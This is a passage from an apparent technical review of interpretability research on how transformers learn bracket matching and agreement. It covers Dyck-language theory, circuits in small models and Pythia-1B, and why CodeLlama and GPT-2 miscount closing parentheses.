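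Some differences between circuits come from the search rather than the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with one group of words also worked on the others. A smaller experiment on agreement gave the same result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. Low overlap between the circuits found at two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism has changed. The shift from L15H7 to L13H7 is much stronger evidence, because Yao and colleagues tested every head directly at each checkpoint.

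Anyone describing the agreement mechanism in Pythia-1B therefore has to specify a point in training. Around step 8,000, even that doesn't identify a single mechanism, because three heads each carried a substantial part of the signal. The general design is more stable than the heads and neurons that implement it, so a researcher could reasonably expect to find the same design after further training, but would have to search for its components again.

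How much the neurons change also depends on which ones researchers count. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 elements of the Python language, such as the "for" loop, through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B. For each element, he tracked the 5% of neurons that responded to it most. None of these sets had settled after two trillion tokens, although the model's loss on the 16 elements where he could measure it had mostly stopped falling within the first 4% of training. In Pythia-1B, by contrast, 18 of the 21 leading neurons at step 18,000 were still there at the end. Wilam points out that each of his sets contains 7,373 neurons chosen by how strongly they respond, while the agreement sets contain a few dozen chosen by their estimated effect on the verb. A small core of influential neurons may stay in place while many weaker ones are replaced, although in seed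 3 of Pythia-410M not even the core survived the loss spike.

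## Bracket matching in small transformers trained only on brackets

Bracket matching allows a cleaner experiment than English agreement because a known algorithm solves it perfectly and researchers can train a small transformer on brackets alone. For agreement, nobody can specify in advance the algorithm a language model should use, so researchers have nothing exact to compare the circuits with. If a simple rule ever leads to a single mechanism, it should do so in transformers trained only on brackets.

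### Dyck languages and the stack

A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings made from k types of brackets. With two types, "[()]" belongs to the language, but "([)]" does not, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In a bounded Dyck language, the depth never exceeds a fixed limit D.

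The standard algorithm uses a stack, a list that changes only at its end. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list, and at each closing bracket it removes the last item and checks that the types match. For the string "([]())", it works like this:

| Symbol read | Stack afterwards | Depth | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | 1 | ) |
| [ | ( [ | 2 | ] |
| ] | ( | 1 | ) |
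| ( | ( ( | 2 | ) |
| ) | ( | 1 | ) |
| ) | empty | 0 | none |

An opening bracket is allowed at every step unless the depth has reached its limit. But at most one type of closing bracket is correct at any step, and the last item on the stack determines which.

In code the brackets are literal, as in "f(a[i])". In English, a subject works like an opening bracket that its verb must close. In "The keys that the man holds are", the plural "keys" opens first and the singular "man" second, then "holds" closes "man" and "are" closes "keys", which gives "([])". Another reason to use Dyck languages is a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger, which shows that every context-free language (one that a grammar can generate by rewriting one symbol at a time, whatever surrounds it) can be made from a Dyck language by filtering it with a simpler language and renaming the symbols. Dyck languages with a limit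 on nesting depth are closer to real English, where clauses rarely nest more than three deep.

### What a transformer of fixed size can do

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads only from the position with the highest score, cannot recognise a Dyck language of unlimited depth, even with one type of bracket. The proof shows that a small fraction of the symbols can be fixed so that they draw every head's attention, and the output then depends on at most a fixed number of the other symbols, however long the string is. If the string also starts with a long run of opening brackets and ends with an equally long run of closing ones, the middle can still make it valid or invalid, but the output depends on very little of the middle, so the model must get some strings wrong. For ordinary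 attention, which spreads its weight across positions, Hahn proved weaker limits that assume the network's functions are smooth.

The problem becomes solvable when nesting depth is bounded by some D. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) gave two designs in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*. The first uses hard attention and D + 1 layers, and each layer cancels the innermost pairs that remain. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) works through the case of one bracket type and depth 2. In "(()())", the first step would cancel the two inner pairs, and the second would cancel the outer pair.

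The other design uses ordinary attention and needs only two layers, regardless of the depth limit. The first layer attends to all earlier tokens and computes the depth at each position. For example, if opening brackets count as +1 and closing ones as −1, their plain average is the depth divided by the number of tokens. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. That bracket must be the last item on the stack, because any earlier opening bracket at the same depth must have closed before this one opened.

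These designs need numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the string's length to distinguish all positions. With extra assumptions, such as giving the model the string's length as an input, the two-layer design also handles unlimited depth. Yao, Peng and colleagues avoid Hahn's limit because their normalisation step is not smooth enough for his proof to apply. Other ways around the limit let the model grow. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers can recognise every context-free language if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length and the input includes enough blank padding symbols.

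### Solving brackets without looking at the stack

A trained model that uses the two-layer design should have a second-layer head that puts nearly all its attention weight on the last unmatched opening bracket, a pattern called stack-like attention. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a two-layer transformer can predict Dyck strings optimally without this pattern.

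They assumed that the first layer's output e at each position depends only on that bracket's type and depth. The second layer's attention then has to satisfy what they call the balance condition:

(e_open − e_close)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e_q − e_q′) = 0

Here "open" and "close" are any matching pair of brackets, q and q′ are any two closing brackets after which at least one bracket is still open, and W_K and W_Q are the matrices that produce the second layer's keys and queries. The difference between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket is the same whichever q the model is predicting from. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a fixed difference between two scores becomes a fixed ratio between their attention weights.

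The fixed ratio lets matched pairs cancel. Suppose an opening bracket gets twice the weight of its partner, say 0.2 and 0.1 from one position and 0.06 and 0.03 from another. If the opening bracket contributes the vector v per unit of weight and its partner contributes −2v, the pair adds 0.2v − 0.2v = 0 in the first case and 0.06v − 0.06v = 0 in the second. Only the unmatched opening brackets are left, and these are the contents of the stack. In the proof, each combination of type and depth has its own direction, so the MLP can find the deepest bracket still present and predict its partner.

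The condition is also necessary for the model to be optimal on strings of every length. If a pair did not cancel, inserting thousands of copies of it into a string would not change the correct answer, but their combined contribution would outweigh everything else. After normalisation, the vector would no longer show which bracket was still open.

Stack-like attention is one of many patterns that satisfy the condition. Even uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight, satisfies it, with a ratio of 1. After "([]", the square brackets contribute v and −v, which cancel, leaving only the round bracket's contribution. Wen and colleagues fixed a model's attention to be uniform, trained the rest, and got more than 99% accuracy. However, the proof that the condition suffices uses an unusually powerful six-layer MLP in the second layer, which does some of the computation that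 the attention head would otherwise do.

### What trained models learned

Training may not find a solution even if one exists, so Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer models with one head per layer. The training strings had fewer than 28 brackets, two bracket types and a nesting depth of at most 4. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like.

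The patterns also differed between random initialisations. The researchers compared the second-layer patterns of 40 models on the same string by summing the squared differences between their weights. The average difference between two models was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when they built the first layer by hand to supply only type and depth in one particular format. Other formats and learning rates again produced different patterns. Much of the variety therefore seems to come from what the first layer passes on.

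The balance condition was a better guide to behaviour. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, the models did much worse than on short ones, and models that violated the condition more tended to make more errors. When Wen and colleagues penalised the models during training for changing a prediction when matched brackets were added to the front of the string, the violations shrank and accuracy on long strings improved.

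Balance depends on how the keys, queries and contributed vectors work together, so an attention map alone cannot show it. Wen and colleagues call methods that inspect one part at a time "myopic", and they showed that such methods can also find meaningless structure. They trained a one-layer model to copy a bracket string, which requires no knowledge of nesting, and its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. They also proved that two transformers computing different functions can have an identical matrix in the same place, so inspecting single weight matrices is no more reliable. Their criticism does not extend to circuits that researchers have tested by intervention.

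### When stack-like attention does appear

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, got the opposite result with a similar architecture. Their models also had two layers with one head each, and learned languages with 20 to 40 bracket types and depths of up to 18. In nearly all of them, the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the last unmatched opening bracket. Blocking that connection lowered accuracy on pairs at least ten symbols apart by 97 percentage points in the harder languages, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

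The number of bracket types may explain the difference. The cancelling solution in the proof uses a separate direction for each combination of type and depth. It would need 8 directions in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, whose vectors had 50 dimensions, but at least 200 in those of Sharma and colleagues, whose vectors had at most 64. Copying the type of a single bracket takes far fewer dimensions. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Sharma and colleagues also trained on much longer strings.

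Sharma and colleagues also found that examining one part of a model can mislead. A linear classifier could partly recover the depth from the second layer's residual stream, but removing the direction it used from that stream had almost no effect on predictions. Removing the corresponding directions from the head's queries and keys sharply reduced its attention to the right bracket. The model used the depth information to direct attention, and what remained in the stream afterwards was probably no longer needed.

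One training run reached similar accuracy with the specialised head in the first layer instead of the second. The layer also varied between runs when the researchers trained the architecture on artificial agreement sentences with up to three distractors. In three of four runs, blocking the second layer's connection from the verb position to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth model also used its first layer, so the researchers had to block the connection in both layers.

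### Nested or merely equal

All these models learned the same rule by different means. Training can also leave the rule itself undecided, as Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained transformers to label strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, two rules are possible:

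Equal-Count: o(n) = c(n)

Nested: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

The string "())(" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not nested, because after three symbols there are more closing brackets than opening ones. The researchers kept all strings of this kind out of the training data, so every training example satisfied both rules or neither. They then tested the models on 1,000 of the excluded strings, which a model would all reject if it followed Nested and all accept if it followed Equal-Count.

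The 270 models differed in the number of layers, the number of heads, the strength of weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), the random initialisation and the order of the data. Every one got at least 99% right on new strings of the kind it had trained on. On the missing strings, they disagreed widely:

| Layers | Models | Accepted every string | Judged by the first symbol | Rejected at least 90% |
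|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

The 18 models in the fourth column accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket, a rule that would have failed on the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned this rule early in training and suppress it only on strings like those in the training data. All 18 were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused circuits.

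Only three of the 270 models rejected every string. More than half fall outside the table's three groups, which means that many had learned something in between, although the researchers describe the models as clustering around distinct rules.

One-layer models never learned Nested, probably because the rule takes two steps. A model has to compute the running count at each position before it can check whether any count is negative, whereas Equal-Count only requires comparing the totals, which one averaging head can do. Two-layer models leaned more towards Nested than three-layer ones, so depth alone did not determine which rule a model learned. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards Nested and the others towards Equal-Count. The number of heads made no significant difference. With all these settings fixed, changing only the initialisation or the data order could move the share of rejected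 strings by more than 90 percentage points. LSTMs were more consistent, and all of them rejected over 60% of the strings.

Attention patterns did help predict which rule a model would follow. Some heads distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Among two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with a head that did this on ordinary strings rejected most of the strings missing from training. However, about a third of the models that rejected most of those strings had no such head.

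Yet the heads that predicted a model's rule did not always implement it. When Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, models whose heads consistently picked out the offending positions rejected fewer of the missing strings, as expected. But models with a more common type of head, which switches between offending and permitted positions depending on how the string ends, rejected more of them. The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so testing on those strings alone would not have revealed either effect.

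### Changing the rule by changing the data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, influenced which rule models learned without adding any string on which the two rules disagree. They used the local learning coefficient, a measure of how tightly the training data constrain a solution's parameters. In theory, if two solutions fit the data equally well, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower coefficient, and they assumed that ordinary training behaves similarly. They estimated how giving each training string more weight would change the coefficients of Nested and Equal-Count models, and found two kinds of string that affected the two coefficients very differently.

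"Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, like "(())))". "Almost equal" strings also have two more of one bracket than the other, but their running count is below zero most of the time, as in "))()(())". Both rules reject both kinds of string. The researchers added more strings of one kind or the other to the training data and trained 100 three-layer models on each version. Models trained on the original data rejected 31% of the missing strings on average. With extra almost-nested strings, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 models learned Equal-Count. With extra almost-equal strings, the average rose to 49.7%.

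As the theory predicted, the added strings in the first result raised the coefficient of Nested models and left that of Equal-Count models nearly unchanged. The second result did not match the theory. The almost-equal strings were supposed to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count models, but they lowered it for both kinds of model, and more for Nested models. Perhaps a model that checks the running count can easily reject strings whose count stays below zero for so long.

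Models trained on the same simple rule can therefore learn different mechanisms, and even those with near-perfect scores in training may follow different rules on inputs unlike those in training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* describes a bracket circuit in the pretrained Pythia-1B. The researchers could not deduce this circuit from the task and had to establish it by intervening on the model.

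## Bracket matching in Pythia-1B: a circuit that keeps a stack

Pythia-1B learned to match brackets, imperfectly, from general text that includes source code, without being trained specifically for the task. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun traced the circuit it uses. They mainly studied the geometry of the loss, and needed to compare their geometric measures with a circuit established by interventions alone. The circuit also shows how close the model comes to the standard stack algorithm.

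### A partial skill

Each test string is the prefix "Brackets:" followed by nested brackets separated by spaces. The main version has four bracket types and nests up to 16 deep, and a simpler one has two types and nests up to 10 deep. Ji and colleagues scored the model only where the next token is a closing bracket. Accuracy is the share of these positions where the model ranks the correct closing bracket first in its whole vocabulary. The contrast is the logit difference between the correct closing bracket and a randomly chosen wrong one.

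With four bracket types, the fully trained model's accuracy is 59.5%. Its top prediction is an opening bracket at 31.0% of the positions, a wrong closing bracket at 6.0% and some other token at 3.5%, so opening brackets make up 77% of the errors. An opening bracket would have been legal at 89% of the scored positions, which means that in many of these errors the model predicted a legal opening bracket where the string happened to close one. Among the four closing brackets, the model ranks the correct one first at 86.0% of positions, compared with 25% for guessing. The contrast is a better measure of bracket matching than accuracy because it doesn't depend on whether the model predicts that a bracket will open or close.

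### Five stages

To find candidates, the researchers set each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs to zero in turn. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until the contrast on two-type strings reached 80% of its normal value, which took 13 components in the fully trained model. They then assigned roles to 26 components using attention patterns, probes, direct logit attribution and path patching, which changes a component's output only on its way to one later component.

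In the string "( [ ( )", for example, the inner round pair is complete but the outer "(" and "[" are still open, so the next closing bracket must be "]". The table gives each component's proposed role at the last token, ")".

| Stage | Components | Role at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the token | MLP 0 and all eight heads of layer 0 | Record that this is a closing round bracket and add information about earlier tokens |
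| Update the stack | MLPs 1 to 5, L1H1, L2H1, L2H5 | Write a code for the stack "( [" |
| Read the required type | L7H2, L7H4, L7H5, L9H4, L14H1 | Attend to opening brackets and copy the type "square" |
| Map it to a closing bracket | MLP 11 | Raise the logit of "]" |
| Shape the prediction | MLPs 13 to 15 | Partly counteract the preference for "]" |

MLP 0 works as a lookup table. Pythia runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so MLP 0 receives only the current token's embedding and gives the same output for every ")".

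Despite the name of the second stage, Pythia can't update a stack one bracket at a time, because five layers are too few to take one step per symbol in a string of more than a hundred symbols. The experiments show that these components write the contents of the stack, but not how they compute those contents.

In the third stage, L14H1 finds the open bracket less reliably than the specialised heads in small transformers do. The matching bracket gets the most attention in only 17.6% of cases, averaged over distances of 2 to 24 tokens. But the head does select by content. When Ji and colleagues replaced the key at the matching bracket with one from a string that had a different type of opening bracket in the same place, average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063. Three quarters of the head's key and query coordinates carry no position information. When attention was computed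 from those alone, the matching bracket still got the most attention in 15.3% of cases. It almost never did when attention was computed from only the other coordinates.

The later stages overlap. L14H1 comes after MLP 11 and contributes directly to the logits of the closing brackets. Removing that contribution lowers accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, and removing MLP 11's lowers it by 8.4. MLPs 13 to 15 work against the correct answer, and removing the relevant part of any one of them raises accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points. The agreement circuit in the same model also ends with several neurons that work against the correct verb.

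### How the model encodes a stack

Ji and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the part of the residual stream that varies with the stack. For the stack "( [" it is

h ≈ b + o₁ + e₁(round) + o₂ + e₂(square)

Here b is a constant vector, o₁ and o₂ indicate that the first and second places on the stack are occupied, and e₁ and e₂ give the type of bracket in each place. The four possible type vectors for a place sum to zero, so they span three dimensions. Occupancy adds one more, so each place needs four dimensions and a code for six places needs 24.

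The four type vectors form a tetrahedron, so no type lies between two others, as some would if all four were on a single line like the one for grammatical number. In a separate set of fully nested strings up to 15 deep, the tetrahedron had nearly the same shape at every place on the stack, but it was about six times larger at the fifteenth than at the first. In those strings, a bracket in the fifteenth place is always the next one to close, which may be why the signal for its type is so strong.

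Pythia's stack is a noisy version of the one in the algorithm, at least as far as a linear classifier can decode it. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the residual stream at layer 5 to identify the bracket type at each stack position, counting from the outermost. On new strings, the classifiers were right 79% of the time for the first position, 61% for the second, 57% for the third and 50% for the fourth.

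### Keeping and removing subspaces

Information that a classifier can read may go unused, as Sharma and colleagues found for depth in small transformers. For Pythia, the researchers therefore intervened on four subspaces of the 2,048-dimensional residual stream:

| Subspace | Dimensions | Built from |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 11 | MLP 0's outputs for different tokens |
| Stack | 24 | The fitted code for six places |
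| Position | 32 | The average stream at each position in the string |
| Answer | 3 | The unembedding columns of the four closing brackets, minus their average |

In the first test, they kept only the part of 24 components' outputs that lies in these subspaces, and replaced the layer 0 heads' outputs with their average at each position. This preserved 0.763 of the contrast on strings they had not used to fit the subspaces.

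The 0.763 figure comes from a version that combines the stack codes of several layers, with up to 190 dimensions per component. A narrower version, with 38 dimensions and no position subspace, preserved only 0.449. The researchers preserved 0.903 when they chose directions without any hypothesis, keeping the 128 along which each MLP's output varies most and 64 for each head. The named variables therefore carry much of the signal but don't fully describe it. The 0.763 figure is also not a faithfulness score for the circuit, because more than 100 other components ran normally.

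The second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed the stack subspace from the outputs of the eight second-stage components on 384 new strings, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size from the same components left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the drop came from removing those particular directions. Removing the answer subspace from 15 later components reduced accuracy to 39.3%, compared with 60.4% to 61.8% for random subspaces.

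After the stack removal, the model kept 37% of its contrast, so it still tended to rank the correct closing bracket above a wrong one. Some information about the required bracket type must bypass the removed directions. Accuracy may also have dropped so much partly because the model predicted opening brackets more often, which the contrast would not measure.

The eight components differ in importance. Removing the stack subspace from MLP 3 alone lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, while removing it from MLP 2 alone did not lower accuracy but reduced the contrast by 18%.

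### Which variables the model has to learn

Even before training, when Pythia-1B's weights are random, a linear probe at layer 2 predicts depth in strings with two bracket types with an R² of 0.864, where 1 would be perfect. Random attention heads probably average fairly evenly over earlier tokens, which is enough to make depth readable. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found that a random transformer can learn to balance parentheses when training adjusts only its embedding layers.

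The R² for the distance back to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, measured on the same strings, rises from 0.034 at the start of training to 0.558 by step 2,000 and 0.684 at the end. A total count is not enough to compute this distance, because the model has to work out which earlier brackets are still open. But none of the four subspaces represents distance directly, so the removal tests don't show whether Pythia uses it. Depth matters for some tasks and not others. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) found that it was essential in one-layer models on a task where the legal next symbols depend only on how many brackets of each type are open.

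The heads that do the reading changed during training, as they did for agreement. On two-type strings at step 1,000, zeroing L7H4 reduced the contrast by 0.28, while zeroing L7H5 or L7H2 made almost no difference. At step 3,000, zeroing L7H5 had the largest effect of the three (0.24), and at the end of training, zeroing L7H2 did (0.22). By then, zeroing L7H4 or L7H5 slightly increased the contrast, although both are among the 26 components. In the search that restores components one at a time, the circuit shrank from 24 components to 13, though it grew slightly from 16 at step 16,000 to 17 at step 32,000.

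### The eight heads of layer 0

For much of training, the layer 0 heads are redundant, meaning the model can do without any one of them but not without all eight. For four-type strings, the table compares the loss of contrast from zeroing all eight heads at once with the sum of the losses from zeroing each one alone. A negative number means the contrast rose.

| Training step | All eight together | Sum of single effects |
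|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, the model's normal contrast is 3.55, so losing all eight heads removes almost four fifths of it. A researcher who tested only single heads would have concluded that layer 0 attention hardly matters. Cancellation between positive and negative effects cannot explain the gap between the joint and single-head results, because the absolute values of the single-head effects add up to only 0.46.

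By the end of training, the redundancy has mostly disappeared. The normal contrast is still 3.54, but the joint effect has fallen to nearly the sum of the single effects. The model apparently came to depend less on these heads as a group and more on each head's separate contribution.

The heads' contribution is less clear than their place in the first stage suggests. In a test of the fully trained model on longer strings, zeroing the outputs of all eight heads reduced the contrast by 1.78, but replacing them with the average for each position reduced it by only 0.14. Most of the effect of zeroing must therefore come from losing a signal that is much the same for every string, which later components may need to work normally.

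### Brackets in ordinary text

Ji and colleagues found the circuit in one model using artificial strings, and they did not search for a circuit on natural text containing brackets. They did test the same subspaces on natural text, at 177 closing brackets. Removing the stack subspace reduced accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%, so directions fitted on artificial strings also matter in natural text. The drop was larger on artificial strings of the same length, from 60.1% to 20.9%. Removing the answer subspace reduced accuracy by 6.8 points on natural text, compared with 26.0 on the artificial strings.

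The layer 0 heads also behave differently on natural text. Replacing their outputs with position averages reduced the contrast by 1.69, about 13% of its normal value, compared with 4% on artificial strings. These heads evidently carry more information about the particular text when it contains more than brackets. A circuit found on natural text could therefore give them a different role and include components that the model doesn't use on artificial strings.

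A smaller model gives some idea of how complicated such a circuit might be. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model trained on general text into about 10,000 simple pieces and traced how it predicts ">" after "< u , v". The circuit has 158 pieces, which are much smaller units than Pythia's heads and MLPs. Attention in layers 1 and 2 carries information about "<" to the last token, and layer 2 uses some of what layer 1 brought there. With layer 2's contribution removed, the model still gave some probability to a closing bracket, but mostly to the wrong kind. The probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.02, and that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

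Bushnaq and colleagues also found a 14-piece version of the circuit that predicts ">" when all the other pieces are switched off. It fails completely when the others are partly switched off in the most damaging combination, so it omits much of what normally suppresses competing predictions. Even the larger circuit explains only one prompt, which has a single open bracket and which the model can complete without keeping a stack.

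## Closing parentheses in code: why CodeLlama and GPT-2 miscount

A model that matches several types of bracket needs something like the stack in Pythia-1B. When every bracket is round, the model only has to count how many are still open, yet language models sometimes get even this wrong in simple code. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) looks for the reason in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. It concludes that most of them contain heads that choose the right number of parentheses, but many less reliable components outweigh these heads. An earlier, smaller study, *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025), examines one of the seven models, CodeLlama 7B.

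Each prompt in Rai and colleagues' study has a comment such as "#print the string 454", followed by an unfinished line of Python such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing parentheses. The comment shows that the number is complete. Without it, the model could reasonably continue with more digits. All seven models have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model has to get the whole count right in one prediction. If it starts with "))" when the line needs four, it rarely adds the other two.

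All the models score 100% on lines that need one or two closing parentheses, except CodeLlama, which scores 99% on lines that need one. The table shows their accuracy on lines that need three and four, and how many of their attention heads are accurate, by the test described below, on one count or on several.

| Model | Three needed | Four needed | Heads accurate on one count | Heads accurate on several | All heads |
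|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 11 | 1 | 144 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 10 | 2 | 384 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 18 | 4 | 720 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 | 1,024 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% | 27 | 7 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 | 1,024 |

The 150 prompts for each count differ only in the three-digit number, so each percentage is closer to the result of one test case than of 150 independent ones. This explains why so many scores are near 0 or 100%.

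### What each component would choose alone

Rai and colleagues used direct logit attribution to score the components. They counted a head as correct on a prompt if its output at the last token contributed more to the logit of the correct parenthesis token than to the logits of the other three. They scored MLP neurons the same way, after discarding those whose output vector neither strongly promotes nor strongly suppresses any of the four tokens.

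They say a component has a "sound mechanism" if it is right on at least 70% of the prompts for more than one count, and they call less reliable components "faulty". In CodeLlama, 27 heads reach 70% on one count, six on two and one on all four. Among the neurons, 852 reach it on one count, six on two and none on more. Accuracy on a single count is not evidence that a component counts, because one that always favours ")))" is right whenever the line needs three.

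Only head 0 of layer 30 (L30H0) works for all four counts. It is right on nearly every prompt, while the full model averages 96%. The gap is larger in GPT-2 XL, where head L30H16 is accurate on one, two and three parentheses but the full model fails every prompt that needs three.

Llama 2 also has an accurate head at L30H0, but it works only for two and three parentheses. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further on code, and this training seems to have extended the head to more cases. During the same training, accuracy on four parentheses rose from 1% to 87%.

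### Two heads that attend to the same place

Miller, Rai and Yao used only 168 prompts, but theirs were more varied. The prompts contained nested calls to "str", "list" and "set", with 2 to 12 opening parentheses, some already closed. For example, "print(list(list(tuple([2]))" opens four parentheses and closes two, so it needs two more closing parentheses.

When two closing parentheses are needed, heads L30H0 and L27H24 contribute most to the right answer. Both attend mainly to the innermost function call that is still open, which is the first "list" in this example. That call is two levels deep, which matches the number of parentheses needed. A head that attends there could therefore copy the depth if earlier layers had computed it, perhaps by averaging over the brackets, but neither study tested this.

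L30H0 favours the right number of parentheses for each prompt, whereas L27H24 always favours two, which helps when the line needs two but works against the right answer when it needs three or four. Attention patterns alone would not have shown which head is reliable.

These prompts are also better evidence than the later study's that L30H0 tracks open parentheses. In the later study's prompts, no parentheses have been closed yet, so the number needed always equals the number opened and rises with the length of the line. A head that responded only to length could get a perfect score on them.

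In the earlier study, CodeLlama correctly answered every prompt that needed two or four closing parentheses, but failed 20 of the 84 that needed three. The prompts it failed all had nine to eleven opening parentheses, while those that needed four closing parentheses never had more than eight. CodeLlama therefore seems to have trouble with keeping count over a long line rather than with producing ")))".

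### One neuron for two counts

A neuron is more limited than a head because it can only scale one fixed output vector. In CodeLlama, the output vector of neuron 11 in layer 19 has ")" among the ten tokens it suppresses most, and ")))" and "))))" among the 50 it promotes most. The neuron's activation averages −1.04 when the line needs one closing parenthesis and 1.29 when it needs four. A negative activation reverses the vector's effect, so the neuron promotes ")" when one is needed.

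The next table combines these two activations with invented values for the output vector.

| Token | Effect per unit of activation | One needed (−1.04) | Four needed (1.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ")" | −0.40 | 0.42 | −0.52 |
| "))" | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| ")))" | 0.30 | −0.31 | 0.39 |
| "))))" | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.45 |

Any positive activation puts "))))" first and any negative one puts ")" first, so the neuron can never rank "))" or ")))" highest. This is why no neuron can be accurate on more than two counts. The neuron also hardly separates three from four, since it raises ")))" by 0.39 when it raises "))))" by 0.45, so other components have to distinguish them.

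CodeLlama's neuron activations can change sign because the neurons are gated, like those in Gemma 2B. Pythia's ungated neurons can barely go below zero, yet two of them also count as accurate on both one and four closing parentheses. This is because the scoring method considers only which token ranks first, so even a very weak negative activation is enough for a neuron to count as accurate.

An attention head's output can point in different directions, so L30H0 can favour any of the four tokens depending on the prompt.

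### Many unselective contributions

Rai and colleagues also measured how selectively each component promotes a token. They treated a token as promoted if its score was at least half the component's highest score for any token. For each number of closing parentheses, half of the test prompts needed the corresponding token. Recall is the share of those prompts on which the component promotes the token, and precision is the share of its promotions of that token that occur on those prompts. A component that always promotes ")))" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%.

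Most components have low precision and low recall. A few have high recall, but none has high precision. Even components that rank the right token first usually promote some wrong ones too, and the model's answer comes from the sum of many such contributions.

Low precision does not necessarily cause mistakes. A head that adds 2 points to all four tokens has low precision but doesn't change which one the model chooses. But suppose a line needs four parentheses. One reliable head adds 2.0 to the lead of "))))" over ")))", while 30 other heads each subtract 0.1. The total is −1.0, so the model closes only three. Doubling the reliable head's output would raise the total to 1.0 and correct the answer.

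A prediction with many contributors can still depend on a few of them. Bushnaq and colleagues traced a large circuit for closing an angle bracket, and removing the two pieces with the largest direct contributions lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046. Neither study of parentheses reports how well CodeLlama does when only L30H0, its best head, is removed, so it is unclear how much the model relies on that head.

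### Scaling up the reliable heads

If reliable heads are outweighed, strengthening them should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues' method, RASTEER, ranks components first by the number of counts on which they are accurate, then by a score that combines precision and recall. It then multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked components by a constant between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on separate prompts. It uses the same components and the same multiplier for every token and every count, because in real use nobody would know beforehand how many parentheses a line needs.

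Scaling up ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. Five heads were enough for three parentheses. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% for every number of parentheses, except GPT-2 Small on four. Scaling neurons had little or no effect, especially in the smaller models.

The researchers compared this with a ranking based on activation patching, which also finds heads that affect the answer only through later components. They replaced one opening parenthesis in the prompt with two and measured how much each head's changed activation altered the prediction. They kept all the MLPs in each circuit, required a faithfulness of 0.9, and counted each head separately at each token position. The resulting circuits were often large. By this count, CodeLlama's circuit had 5 heads for three parentheses but 152 for four. GPT-2 Large's circuit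 had 4,902 for two parentheses, even though the model makes no mistakes on that task.

Scaling up the heads that ranked highest by patching worked about as well as RASTEER in the models with more than a billion parameters. In the three smaller GPT-2 models, it did not help with four parentheses. In GPT-2 Medium, scaling up ten heads chosen by RASTEER gave about 100% accuracy, but also scaling up five heads that the patching search had found at earlier tokens reduced it to 4%. Those five heads probably matter because they prepare information for later heads, which may not work properly when that information is unusually strong.

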